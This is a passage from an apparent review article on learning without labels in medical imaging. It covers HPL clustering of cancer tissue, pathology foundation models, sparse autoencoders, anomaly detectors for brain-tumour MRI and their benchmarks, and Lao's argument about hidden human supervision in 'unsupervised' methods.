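The researchers also ran HPL on ten types of cancer together and got 34 clusters, many of which spanned several organs. Some showed immune cells heavily infiltrating islands of cancer, and others showed orderly glands or poorly organised, invasive growth. The strongest groups reflected tissue architecture and immune cells more than the organ the cancer came from. However, the researchers were looking for features common to many cancers and chose the clustering resolution to suit that aim.

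### HPL on colon cancer and mesothelioma

Liu, Polack and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised learning reveals clinically relevant histomorphological patterns for therapeutic strategies*, applied HPL to 435 slides of colon cancer and got 47 clusters. Two pathologists and a researcher described 32 tiles from each. The clusters fell into eight larger families: healthy and precancerous colon, dead tissue, mucus-rich areas, immune cells, muscle, fat, tumour stroma and tumour epithelium (the cancer cells with their glands). Even these broad families divide the tumour, with its cells in one, its supporting tissue in another and mucus-producing tumours in a third. A cluster of precancerous tissue linked the healthy clusters to the tumour-cell clusters, as one would expect if the change from one to the other is gradual.

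Liu and colleagues also tested whether a person could see the differences between clusters. The researcher viewed three sets of five tiles, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd set. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Over 50 trials per cluster, she was right every time for 17 clusters and between 84% and 98% of the time for the rest. Results were similar on slides from a separate clinical trial, whose tiles the team had assigned to clusters by their nearest neighbours. The researcher had already helped to describe the clusters, which may have made the task easier. Most mistakes involved clusters that lay close together or belonged to the same family.

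Seyedshahi, Rakovic and colleagues (2025), in *A histomorphological atlas of resected mesothelioma discovered by self-supervised learning*, studied mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs nearly always caused by asbestos. They also got 47 clusters, from 3,446 slides and about 3.2 million tiles. Pathologists from three centres named the clusters without seeing the full slides or diagnoses. The pathologists' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for complete agreement), ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 depending on the feature. That is modest, but Seyedshahi and colleagues say it is typical of diagnostic tasks in mesothelioma.

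The subtypes of mesothelioma did not closely match the clusters. Nine clusters were significantly associated with the non-epithelioid subtype, which contains spindle-shaped cells, but the pathologists unanimously saw non-epithelioid cancer in only three. The other six included muscle, scar-like plaque and even epithelioid tumour. Such clusters can help predict a diagnosis without showing its defining features, for instance if one subtype's slides contain more muscle because it invades the chest wall more often.

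In all three cancers, the survival models reached a concordance index of 0.65 on patients from outside the training data. For colon cancer, a model using age, sex, stage and the proportion of stroma reached 0.58, but both estimates have wide intervals. The two later studies extend HPL to new cancers, but they share several authors with the original study, so they are not independent replications.

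### What pathology foundation models add

UNI and similar encoders learned from far more tissue than HPL's encoder, but most of the evidence about them comes from probes trained with labels, which test whether categories can be separated rather than whether they form groups without labels.

Few-shot tests use fewer labels. Ding, Wagner and colleagues (2024) introduced TITAN, which produces one embedding for a whole slide, in *Multimodal Whole Slide Foundation Model for Pathology*. They report that it did better than earlier slide encoders when given between 1 and 16 labelled examples per class, on tasks with up to 108 types of cancer. A single example per class can do little more than name a region of the embedding space, so success with one example suggests that members of the class already lie fairly close together. The researcher still supplies the list of classes and at least one example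 of each.

TITAN's training also used language. Ding and colleagues trained it first on images alone and then on pathology reports and machine-written captions. Even in the first stage, its input came from a version of CONCH, a patch encoder trained on captioned images. TITAN is therefore weak evidence about what a system can learn from images alone.

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, examined UNI's internal organisation more directly. They took its signals for each patch from a middle layer, arranged them on a two-dimensional map and divided the map into a grid. For each square, they averaged the signals and adjusted a random image until its signals nearly matched that average. The resulting pictures show what sort of tissue each part of the map represents. They had added a classifier trained with labels on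 top of UNI but kept UNI's weights frozen, so the labels could not have changed the arrangement.

The map separated the main tissue types well on the colorectal patches of CRC-100K. Maps of different cancers also separated broad groups, but closely related cancers overlapped. Four pathologists labelled the generated pictures, and their agreement was 0.58 for colorectal tissue, 0.82 for broad groups of cancers and 0.11 for subclasses. Low agreement could partly reflect poor pictures, but the overlap was greatest where pathologists also disagreed about real patches, as with cancers of the colon and rectum, which look similar under the microscope.

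In unaided clustering, UNI's embeddings can still mix benign with cancerous glands, as the k-means result described earlier showed.

### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering puts each tile into one group, although a tile may show cancer, inflammation and a blood vessel at once. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by describing an embedding as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, write it as

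*z* = TopK(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc) and *x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

- *x* is the encoder's embedding and *x̂* the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.
- *z* holds the strength of each feature. There are usually several times as many features as numbers in *x*.
- TopK keeps the strongest features and sets the others to zero. In this version it keeps an average of *k* per image over a batch.
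- *W*_enc, *W*_dec, *b*_enc and *b*_dec are the values that training adjusts. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction in the embedding space that one feature stands for.

The main part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

Older versions keep every feature but add a penalty, λ Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|, which pushes weak features towards zero. In both cases the autoencoder rebuilds each embedding from a small number of directions. This works best with directions that recur in many images, such as one for glands and another for dense immune cells. The embedding of a tile with both might be 3 times the first direction plus 2 times the second. Training needs no labels, but the features come out as numbers in a list, and someone has to work out what each one represents by looking at the images that activate it.

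### Anatomy in CT and MRI scans

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied this approach to 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from two existing encoders, DINOv3 and BiomedParse, and from a BiomedParse network with random weights. The training loss averaged reconstruction error over four nested sets of features, so that the first features had to capture coarse structure and later ones could add detail.

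They then used the embeddings, or the sparse features, to classify the anatomy in each image. They also scored each feature's consistency across the ten images that activated it most, by multiplying how much the sets of visible organs overlap by how far the feature concentrates on a few of 121 organ labels. The table gives ranges over 32 autoencoder settings, except in the column for the best sparse features, which is calculated from the share of the full embedding's AUC that Wesp and colleagues report.

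| Network | AUC, full embeddings | AUC, best sparse features | Consistency of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.912 | about 0.85 | 0.356 to 0.714 |
| BiomedParse | 0.907 | about 0.82 | 0.036 to 0.394 |
| BiomedParse with random weights | – | 0.651 (lowest 0.606) | 0.038 to 0.202 |

The fair comparison is between sparse features, and the gap there is still large, with about 0.85 for DINOv3 and at most 0.651 for the random network. The autoencoder sometimes reconstructed the random network's embeddings as accurately as those of the trained networks, so good reconstruction alone does not show that features are medically meaningful.

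Only DINOv3 bears on what a system can learn without labels, because it was trained mostly on web images and without medical categories. BiomedParse was trained on medical images with outlined structures and a text description of each outline. A language model that could also interpret images described 100 features from each network, using the images and data such as the body part. A second copy of the model then picked the right description from five options for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, where guessing would give 20. DINOv3's higher consistency is more striking given BiomedParse's detailed training in anatomy. However, the descriptions of DINOv3's features came from a model trained on medical language, even though the features themselves arose without medical labels.

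None of this shows that DINOv3 separates tumours. Wesp and colleagues say that their dataset excludes pathological cases, and their tests used labels for organs and other properties of the scan. Tumours vary more in shape and position than an organ such as the liver, so features that work well for organs may not work well for tumours.

### Tumour features in pathology encoders

Microscope slides give more direct evidence. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on a pathology encoder's embeddings of 141.1 million tiles from TCGA, covering 32 groups of cancers. The examples they show include patterns that nobody had defined in advance, such as plates of liver cells, striped muscle, gland formation and keratinisation (the production of the tough protein found in skin).

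Qin and colleagues then used labels to look for features connected with a diagnosis. The leading feature was keratinisation in squamous lung cancer, gland formation in lung adenocarcinoma, and nuclei of irregular size and shape in high-grade kidney cancer. Pathologists use these features to classify tumours. But healthy tissue can also contain glands, and healthy skin produces keratin, so neither feature is enough by itself to identify a tumour.

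The researchers also used the features to alter images and observed how a separate classifier, trained on diagnoses, responded. Changing about 6% of the tiles on slides of normal colon raised the classifier's estimated probability of cancer almost to 1. Steering a single feature often caused unwanted changes or visible flaws. The images looked more coherent when the researchers steered towards the whole pattern of features in a typical example. This suggests that the appearance of cancer is spread over several features, at least in this autoencoder.

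Vilars and colleagues checked features against gene activity instead of asking pathologists. A laboratory method had recorded where particular genes were active in 27 tissue sections from 13 organs. The researchers used known marker genes to map 52 cell identities, nine of them types of cancer cell. For each of 11 encoders, they trained a sparse autoencoder, combined its features into 3,000 groups and looked for the group whose activity best followed each map. A group scored lower if it also followed other cell identities, so one that responded to anything abnormal would score poorly.

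The eight pathology encoders scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and the three encoders trained on general images scored between 0.214 and 0.232. UNI2 was not significantly better than its predecessor, UNI. The pathology encoders were much better at finding some cancer cells. For one type with stem-cell features, the best group's correlation with the gene map averaged 0.54 for the pathology encoders and 0.18 for the general ones. The general encoders did about as well on ovarian carcinoma, which suggests that broad differences in appearance were enough to distinguish this tumour. The ovarian gene map came from a single section, so the result may not hold for other patients.

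Vilars and colleagues describe the method as label-free because neither the encoder nor the autoencoder received gene data during training. They did use the gene maps to choose which of the 3,000 groups to count, much as researchers used labelled pictures to find the cat neuron. They also trained a probe with labels for 27 identities that occurred in at least two sections. Its average correlation with the gene maps was between 0.33 and 0.54, depending on the encoder, while the best unlabelled groups reached 0.21 to 0.37. The embeddings held more information about cell types than any one group of features did.

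### One group or many

In this evidence, learning systems usually split "tumour" into many groups. HPL divided lung adenocarcinoma by growth pattern, inflammation and cohesion, and colon cancer into cells and stroma. A single tumour group is most likely when the images come from one organ, show one kind of cancer and leave out ambiguous tissue, as in CRC-100K. HPL's map of lung tissue still put most of the cancer on one side, so its tumour clusters have something in common. A coarser clustering might join them, but it might equally join solid tumour to dense inflammation, since both are crowded with dark nuclei.

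Tumour can also be a minor part of a group that forms around something else. Several widespread clusters in mesothelioma were mixtures of this kind, including one of fat that tumour cells had infiltrated. An algorithm that compares whole tiles may give more weight to the fat than to the few cancer cells in it, even though those cells decide a pathologist's diagnosis.

Some categories cannot be determined from a single tile. Pathologists call a colon cancer mucinous if more than half of the tumour is mucus-rich. HPL can group the mucus-rich tiles, but applying the rule requires adding up the tiles from one tumour, and the one-half threshold comes from medical convention.

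A pathologist who groups seven solid patterns, a lepidic pattern and a few scattered cells under "tumour" is therefore using knowledge that the encoder never received, about how such cells arise and behave. Pathologists can sometimes use the clusters to correct the names they give. Seyedshahi and colleagues found a cluster that the pathologists called "transitional mesothelioma", an appearance between the epithelioid and spindle-cell forms. It was fairly common in patients whose official diagnosis was epithelioid, and among those patients it predicted a worse outcome. Pathologists find this pattern hard to identify, so the official diagnoses may have missed a difference that the clustering detected.

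## Tumour as a departure from the normal

Clustering can only find a category whose members resemble one another, and tumours often don't. Anomaly detection avoids this problem by learning what healthy tissue looks like and treating a tumour as a departure from it, so tumours don't need to resemble one another.

*MedIAnomaly* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of thirty anomaly detection methods, defines the task as learning a score that is lower for any normal image than for any abnormal one. The system usually learns this score from normal images alone, because these are plentiful and fairly similar, whereas diseases vary and many are rare. More than 7,000 diseases each affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. Choosing which images count as healthy is arguably a form of labelling.

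### Rebuilding the scan

Most anomaly detectors for medical images work by compressing and rebuilding each scan. The hope is that a network trained on healthy scans can produce only healthy anatomy, so that it replaces a tumour with something like the tissue that should be there. For each voxel *i* (a point in a three-dimensional scan), the anomaly score is the residual

*r*ᵢ = |*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ|

where *x*ᵢ is the brightness in the scan and *x̂*ᵢ the brightness in the reconstruction. The system marks every voxel whose residual is at least τ, a threshold that someone has to set. Here are six voxels from an imaginary T2-weighted scan:

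| Voxel | What is there | Scan | Reconstruction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy tissue | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Healthy tissue | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Tumour | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 4 | Tumour | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 5 | Tumour, as bright as healthy tissue | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 6 | Edge of a fluid-filled cavity | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

With τ at 0.2, the system marks voxels 3 and 4. It finds two of the three tumour voxels with no false alarms, and the Dice score is 2 × 2/(2 + 3) = 0.8. Lowering τ to 0.1 adds a false alarm at voxel 6, where the network has blurred the edge of the cavity, and the Dice score falls to 0.67. The system would mark voxel 5, the remaining tumour voxel, only if τ dropped to 0.01, and it would then mark every other voxel too.

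Cai and colleagues describe two ways reconstruction goes wrong. First, a network may generalise and rebuild a tumour even though it has never seen one. If it had rebuilt voxel 3 at 0.75, the residual would have been 0.05 and the system would have missed the tumour. Second, networks make errors on healthy tissue, especially at sharp boundaries like the one in voxel 6. Compressing the scan more makes a tumour harder to copy but also tends to blur healthy anatomy. Better reconstruction would not help with voxel 5, because even a perfect replacement by healthy tissue would barely change its brightness.

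Many newer methods damage the scan before rebuilding it, so that less of the tumour appears in the rebuilt image. Masked reconstruction hides parts of the image, and diffusion models add random noise and then remove it in steps. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, note that these models tend either to copy the anomaly or to generate healthy tissue that differs from the patient's own.

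### Comparing with stored healthy tissue

Another family of methods works with embeddings instead of brightness. Some of these methods rebuild the embeddings, while others pass healthy scans through a frozen encoder and store the embeddings of small patches in a memory bank *M*. AnomalyDINO, which uses DINOv2 as its encoder, scores a new patch *u* by

*a*(*u*) = min [1 − cos(*f*(*u*), *g*)], taken over all *g* in *M*

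Here *f*(*u*) is the embedding of the patch, *g* is a stored healthy embedding and cos is cosine similarity. The score depends only on the most similar healthy patch. If the memory bank contains only (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a new patch with embedding (0.6, 0.8) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.96, so its score is 0.04. A patch with embedding (0, 1) has similarities of 0 and 0.6, so its score is 0.4.

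A tumour with an unusual texture can get a high score this way even if its brightness is normal, provided that the encoder represents the texture. However, Cai and colleagues point out that embeddings lose detail about the shapes and edges of lesions, which makes small lesions hard to locate.

### A benchmark of eight methods

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) compared eight methods on brain MRI in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*. They trained each method separately on 2,976 T1-weighted and 2,972 T2-weighted scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, taken on six scanners. The test set of 2,221 T1-weighted and 1,262 T2-weighted scans included healthy people and patients with tumours, old strokes, multiple sclerosis or white matter hyperintensities, which are bright spots on T2-weighted images that become common with age.

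Much earlier work chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test scans, which often contained only one kind of lesion. In a clinic, that would amount to knowing the condition in advance. Frotscher and colleagues instead set one threshold per method and image type, using about 92 other scans that covered all four conditions. This is fairer, but it relies on hand-drawn outlines of lesions, and the researchers acknowledge that it departs from unsupervised learning.

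They used the same outlined scans to decide which stage of training to keep. Many methods performed best before training had finished, and for most of them, getting better at the training task was not associated with getting better at finding lesions.

Average Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65, depending on the method, the lesion and the type of image. With thresholds fixed beforehand, a few were as low as 0.015. The results for the 332 tumour patients, also with fixed thresholds, were as follows:

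| Method | How it works | Dice, T1-weighted | Dice, T2-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIAD | Hides squares of the image and fills them in | 0.161 | 0.236 |
| IterMask | Rebuilds a masked area that shrinks towards the anomaly | 0.297 | 0.257 |
| ANDi | Adds up the errors over many steps of a diffusion model | 0.232 | 0.425 |
| Disyre | Repairs the scan, after training on artificial lesions | 0.264 | 0.645 |
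| FAE | Rebuilds embeddings and compares their local structure | 0.437 | 0.467 |
| UniAD | Rebuilds embeddings after adding noise to them | 0.239 | 0.381 |
| Reverse distillation | Rebuilds embeddings from a compressed code | 0.231 | 0.283 |
| PatchCore | Finds the distance to the nearest stored healthy embedding | 0.321 | 0.372 |

Seven of the eight methods did better on T2-weighted images, where most tumours are bright. Disyre was well ahead on T2-weighted images but only fourth on T1-weighted ones. Its training included removing artificial lesions with random shapes, textures borrowed from other scans and altered brightness. This may have prepared it well for large bright patches, but someone had to design those lesions. The last four methods in the table depend indirectly on labels, because their encoders had learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet.

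The other lesions were generally harder to outline. Dice scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.43 for strokes on scanners that had also supplied training scans, from 0.015 to 0.17 for multiple sclerosis, and from 0.016 to 0.11 for white matter hyperintensities. Among the stroke patients, every method did worse when there was less damaged tissue.

The Dice score accounts for some of this, because it penalises errors more heavily in small regions, but the coarse embeddings probably contribute too. UniAD computes one embedding for each square of 16 by 16 millimetres, and a round lesion 5 millimetres across fills less than a tenth of such a square. Faint lesions were also harder to detect than bright ones.

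### Scanner, age and sex

Frotscher and colleagues ran the methods on scans of healthy people to count false alarms. PatchCore wrongly marked 0.03% of voxels on scans similar to the training scans, and 1.8% on scans from machines with a weaker magnet, which were rare in the training set. For IterMask, the figure rose from 1.7% to 16%. The two groups of people may have differed in other ways, so the scanner may not be the whole cause.

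The stroke scans allowed a stricter comparison because the researchers could match patients by how much damaged tissue they had. In the quarter of patients with the most damage, three of the four methods that rebuild images did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners. PatchCore, UniAD and reverse distillation showed no significant drop in any group.

In a set of 725 scans of healthy adults, all eight methods marked more tissue as abnormal in older people. Frotscher and colleagues attribute this to normal changes in the ageing brain. The training set may have increased the effect. About 59% of its scans came from two projects on children, adolescents and young adults, so it included far fewer old brains than young ones. Age had little effect on how well the methods outlined tumours.

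All eight methods also marked more tissue in men than in women. On T1-weighted images, FAE wrongly marked 1.05% of voxels in men and 0.60% in women, while PatchCore marked 0.17% and 0.11%. Brain size is one possible explanation, because men's brains are larger on average and the researchers aligned the scans without rescaling them, but they did not test this. The methods best at finding lesions were among those with the smallest differences between the sexes.

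More healthy scans may not solve such problems, since most methods found lesions about as well when the researchers trained them on only 92 T1-weighted scans, about 3% of the full set. UniAD was the exception, and the rate of false alarms also changed for UniAD and IterMask. The comparison is incomplete because RIAD was too unstable to include and PatchCore's memory bank already came from only 92 scans. The researchers also measured lesion detection only on the small set of scans they had used to choose the thresholds.

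Frotscher and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are the main limit, and that a network cannot learn from healthy scans which departures from normal matter medically. Better methods might solve the first problem, but the second is harder to solve because it concerns what the training data contain.

### Is brightness enough?

Most tumours are bright on T2-weighted and FLAIR images, so a trained network might do little more than find bright tissue. Felix Meissen and colleagues tested this in 2021 on tumours and multiple sclerosis. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee report that, in that test, marking every voxel above a certain brightness on FLAIR images gave better Dice scores than several trained anomaly detectors.

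Cai and colleagues cite related work by Meissen's group that suggests a reason. If a network replaces a tumour of brightness 0.55 with perfect healthy tissue of brightness 0.45, the residual is 0.10, which is less than the 0.15 at the edge of the cavity in the six-voxel example. Ordinary errors on healthy tissue can therefore hide a tumour of moderate brightness even when the reconstruction at the tumour is right. The tissue that stands out is mainly much brighter or darker than normal, and a brightness threshold can find the bright tissue without any training.

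Weak comparisons had also made new methods look better than they were. Cai and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on a public collection of retinal scans and got an AUC of 0.964, whereas an earlier paper had reported 0.830 for an autoencoder. On a collection of images from inside the gut, their autoencoder reached 0.995, close to the best published result. They concluded that these collections are too easy to show whether a new method is an improvement.

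Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee returned to the question of brightness with four recent detectors. REFLECT, UCCD and cDDPM reconstruct the scan, and AnomalyDINO uses a memory bank. All four learned from healthy T2-weighted scans made at two London hospitals and were tested on 312 patients with gliomas. A lower threshold marks more of the tumour but also more healthy tissue, so the researchers adjusted the thresholds until every method wrongly marked the same average volume per patient. When that volume was 20 cubic centimetres, the three reconstruction methods had Dice scores between 0.52 and 0.54, and AnomalyDINO had 0.18.

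The baseline was brightness on the same T2-weighted images, measured relative to the rest of the patient's brain. The reconstruction methods beat it by 0.44 to 0.46 and AnomalyDINO beat it by 0.098, so brightness alone scored about 0.08. The low score isn't surprising, because the normal fluid in and around the brain is also bright on these images. A network trained on healthy scans can learn where to expect that fluid, while a brightness threshold ignores location.

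On FLAIR images that fluid is dark, so brightness is a much better guide. In Dice score, FLAIR brightness beat AnomalyDINO but none of the reconstruction methods. The researchers also measured how well each method ranked voxels, using the AUC, which here is the probability that a tumour voxel scores higher than a healthy one. Within individual patients, FLAIR brightness beat all three reconstruction methods, leading REFLECT, the best of them, by 0.018. When the researchers pooled all patients' voxels, REFLECT led by 0.071. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee suggest that brightness values are not comparable enough between patients. The same problem would hurt a method that applies one threshold to all patients.

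Meissen's objection therefore still partly holds. These reconstruction methods clearly do more than find bright tissue in the images they receive. But none of the four was trained on FLAIR images, so the study did not test whether a network does much better than FLAIR brightness alone when both use the same scan. FLAIR brightness also depends on human knowledge, since physicists designed the technique to remove a signal that can hide lesions.

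The wrongly marked volume also varied widely between patients around the average of 20 cubic centimetres. With thresholds chosen on 24 other patients to stay within that average, REFLECT wrongly marked less than 9 cubic centimetres in half the patients but 604 in the worst case, which is close to half a brain. The three reconstruction methods found between 92% and nearly 100% of the large lesions, but at most 12 of the 165 small ones, defined as those under 17.4 cubic centimetres (a sphere about 32 millimetres across). Some of these small lesions may have been fragments of a larger tumour, since the researchers counted every separate region above a minimum size as a lesion.

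The three methods missed largely the same lesions, which suggests that the misses were due more to the images or the general approach than to any one network. The method with the highest Dice score varied with how the researchers ran the evaluation, and each method came first in at least a quarter of the reasonable ways of scoring.

Which method did better also depended on the healthy scans used for training. UCCD beat REFLECT by 0.042 when both were trained on the London T2-weighted scans, but REFLECT beat UCCD by 0.100 when both were trained on a wider collection. That collection also contained T1-weighted scans, so the reversal may be due more to the type of image than to the people scanned.

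### Why "abnormal" does not mean "tumour"

Every patient in these tumour tests had a tumour, usually a large one, so a system that marks the most unusual part of each scan will often mark the tumour. Disyre's Dice score of 0.645 therefore measures how well it locates something that people have already identified as a tumour, not whether it can tell a tumour from something else.

An old stroke leaves a scar or a fluid-filled hole where brain tissue has died. Like a tumour, this departs from healthy anatomy and can get a high anomaly score. On T1-weighted images from familiar scanners, the same Disyre network, with the same training, outlined strokes better than tumours, with Dice scores of 0.43 and 0.26. It outputs a single number for each voxel, and a residual of 0.35 could come from either a stroke or a tumour.

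In terms of probability, a system that is looking for tumours needs to estimate

*P*(tumour | *x*) = *p*(*x* | tumour) *P*(tumour) / *p*(*x*)

where *x* is the appearance of a piece of tissue. The first factor, *p*(*x* | tumour), is how often tumours look like that, and *P*(tumour) is how common tumours are. Healthy scans can at best show how often healthy tissue looks like *x*. If a stroke and a tumour are equally unlike healthy tissue, knowing this gives no reason to call one of them a tumour and not the other.

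Most of the people a detector flags may not have a tumour. A clinic might scan 1,000 older people, of whom 10 have a tumour and 40 have had a stroke. A detector that flagged all 50 of them and only 2% of the other 950 would be far better than any in these studies, yet only about one in seven of the 69 people it flagged would have a tumour. A further step could sort the flagged regions by appearance, which might well separate strokes from tumours. But that would be clustering again, so it might also separate tumours from one another, and someone would still have to say which groups were tumours.

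Normal ageing raises a different problem, because "normal" can mean either common or healthy. The brain shrinks with age and its fluid-filled cavities widen, so a network trained mostly on young people may flag a scan that is ordinary for a healthy eighty-year-old. Training on more old people, or setting a separate threshold for each age group, might reduce these false alarms.

But a disease can also be common. White matter hyperintensities are spots that indicate damage, often to small blood vessels, and many older people without symptoms have some. A network trained only on images of older people might treat the spots as normal. Frotscher and colleagues counted them as lesions in one collection and assumed that their healthy volunteers were generally free of lesions. Some of the false alarms in older volunteers may have been spots that nobody had outlined. The images show how common such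 spots are, but calling them abnormal is a medical judgement.

The detector flags age-related change and strokes, which are not tumours. It can also miss tumours that look like healthy tissue. At the edges of a diffuse glioma, the scan may show nothing abnormal. Some visible tumours match the surrounding tissue in brightness, as in voxel 5, but another type of image or a better encoder may reveal them, for instance by their texture. Where cancer cells leave no trace in the scan, learning more about healthy anatomy cannot help, because the tissue looks healthy.

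## What counts as being taught

Anomaly detectors don't need tumour labels, but people choose the healthy scans used to train them and usually set their thresholds. Whether that amounts to teaching depends on what counts as supervision. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that a system trained without labels can still receive a good deal of human supervision, and that researchers should state where it comes from. Lao objects that "unsupervised" now covers systems that depend on very different human choices, but accepts the usual definition of unsupervised learning and doesn't object to reliance on human choices.

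### Human choices in unlabelled data

Human knowledge of categories can enter training through curation, the selection of training images. ImageNet's makers organised it around categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. *ReCo* (2022), which used ImageNet without its labels, notes that human workers had checked that each image showed its category. The images still reflect that selection when the category names are deleted.

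People's choices about what to include in one image collection can also influence another. To train DINOv2, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) began with 1.2 billion web images and turned them into embeddings with a self-supervised network. For each image in the larger curated collections, including ImageNet, they typically kept the four most similar web images, which helped to produce a training set of 142 million images. The procedure used no labels or text, but a picture of a spaniel that someone had approved for ImageNet would still bring in about four similar pictures.

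Photographers influence what a network learns even when nobody filters the images. When Lao searched the web for pictures of tigers and cups, most of the tigers stood in the centre in standard poses, and the cups often had their handles on the right. Such pictures help a network learn to separate objects from backgrounds, because the photographer has already put one object in the middle.

Lao also counts the augmentations and the training objective as teaching. Flipping a photograph from left to right rarely changes what it shows, but a flipped road sign can mean the opposite, so someone has to decide whether the network should ignore flips. Contrastive learning assumes that two views of one image show the same thing, which Lao says may not hold for a medical scan with no dominant object. Lao also wants researchers to state assumptions that come from the physical world, such as the rule that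 things that move together belong together.

The lung pathology tiles that HPL clustered came from an archive of tumour samples, so every patient already had a cancer diagnosis. A diagnosis shared by every patient can't show which tiles contain tumour. But including only cancer patients makes tumour tiles common, and a clustering algorithm needs many similar tiles to form a group.

### What "unsupervised" papers rely on

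Lao and several assistants examined all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title that appeared between 2020 and 2025 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They recorded whether each method relied on a pretrained network that the paper did not itself contribute. The share of methods that did rose over the period. Much of the pretraining came from a few families of networks, including DINO and CLIP (which learns to match images with captions).

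Lao worries that researchers may credit a new method with what an earlier network learned. If someone clusters DINOv2 embeddings and finds that dogs form a group, the clustering algorithm may have contributed little, because DINOv2 had already learned from a collection built partly around ImageNet. The count shows that the assumptions behind an "unsupervised" result increasingly come from an earlier network. It doesn't measure human supervision, since DINO's pretraining used no labels.

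### Does DINO need centred objects?

Lao's main experimental evidence is a plot of ImageNet accuracy for networks in the DINO family. Accuracy rises with the number of training images as long as most of them centre on one object, and drops when the training set includes more general images. Lao attributes the drop to a mismatch between the data and the training objective, since more pairs of crops show different objects in crowded scenes. Aubret and colleagues had found this problem even in ImageNet, and *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) had made a similar argument.

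Isolating the effect of centred objects would require training sets that differ in nothing else. Oquab and colleagues trained two networks of the same design for the same number of steps, one on their 142 million curated images and the other on 142 million random images from the same web source.

| Test | What the images show | Curated training images | Random web images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Mostly single objects | 85.8 | 83.3 |
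| ImageNet-A | Objects that are hard to recognise | 73.9 | 59.4 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Species of plants and animals | 82.3 | 68.0 |
| Places205 | Scenes | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| ADE20K (outlining) | Scenes | 47.7 | 48.5 |

Curation helped with single objects and made little difference for scenes. But Oquab and colleagues chose the curated images for their similarity to ImageNet and other collections, so the two training sets differ in how much they resemble the test images as well as in how they frame objects. Shared categories are probably not the main reason for the gap. When the researchers removed the 1,000 test categories from a larger version of ImageNet before training a network on it, accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.3%.

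Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer test in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*. They used a contrastive method to train one network on 118,000 images from ImageNet, which averaged 1.7 objects each, and another on the same number from COCO, which averaged 7.3. With a linear probe, the network trained on ImageNet was better at identifying breeds of pets (68.9% against 62.6%), and the one trained on COCO was better at identifying scenes (47.3% against 45.0%). Lao's plot includes only results on ImageNet, so it could show a drop even if the more general images had improved the network in other ways.

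Van Gansbeke and colleagues also found that the usual crops nearly always overlap, and that forcing them to overlap less did little harm. This counts against the explanation based on mismatched crops. Another possible explanation is that mixing unlike images doesn't help, whatever the images show. Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) found in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* that adding training images from a different domain did not produce more general representations.

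A larger network can make up for much of the difference. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, used DINOv2's method to train networks of up to 7 billion weights on 2 billion web images. The result, Web-DINO, came within 1.5 points of DINOv2 in the ImageNet comparison described earlier. The makers of the image collection had used captions to select the images, so human choices still shaped the training data.

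The evidence therefore supports Lao's general point that the choice of images influences what a network learns, but not the narrower claim that DINO's objective depends on centred objects. UNI is another reason to doubt the narrower claim. It was trained with DINOv2's method on tissue patches that nobody had framed around an object, and its representations of tissue of the same class were still close together. The method probably works there because two crops of a small patch usually show the same kind of tissue.

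### Objections to Lao's argument

Lao answers four objections. One is that every learning system depends on human choices, so the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning is only a matter of words. Lao agrees that learning requires assumptions but sees this as a reason to state them. Another is that researchers should take advantage of regularities like centred objects when the images they care about share them. Lao accepts this, provided that researchers describe how their systems depend on those regularities.

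A more practical objection is that performance matters more than how we classify a method. Lao replies that if we don't know a method's assumptions, we can't tell where its performance will carry over. Some also fear that attention to assumptions will fragment the field, but Lao expects it to make comparisons fairer.

The hardest objection to answer is that everything depends on human choices. If "supervision" covers both an outlined tumour and a photographer's habit of centring the subject, the term no longer distinguishes much. But a centred photograph suggests only that an object is present, while a labelled outline also gives its category. To find out which kind of information a system received, we have to go through its training step by step.

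### Auditing a "fully unsupervised" system

Comas-Quiles, Garcia-Cabrera and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Free Brain Tumor Segmentation*, describe their system as fully unsupervised. It is a reconstruction-based anomaly detector for brain MRI. On 451 test scans from a public competition, it reached a Dice score of 0.422 for whole tumours and a "detection rate" of 89.4%. The steps are as follows:

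| Step | What it builds in about tumours |
|---|---|
| Separate the slices with anomalies from the healthy ones in 1,352 scans of tumour patients, and train only on the healthy ones | Which slices contain a tumour |
| Compress and rebuild four types of MRI image together | Nothing specific, though radiologists use these types because they show tumours well |
| Mark only places that are brighter in the scan than in the reconstruction | Tumours are brighter than healthy tissue |
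| Apply a threshold tuned on validation results | How much brighter they are |
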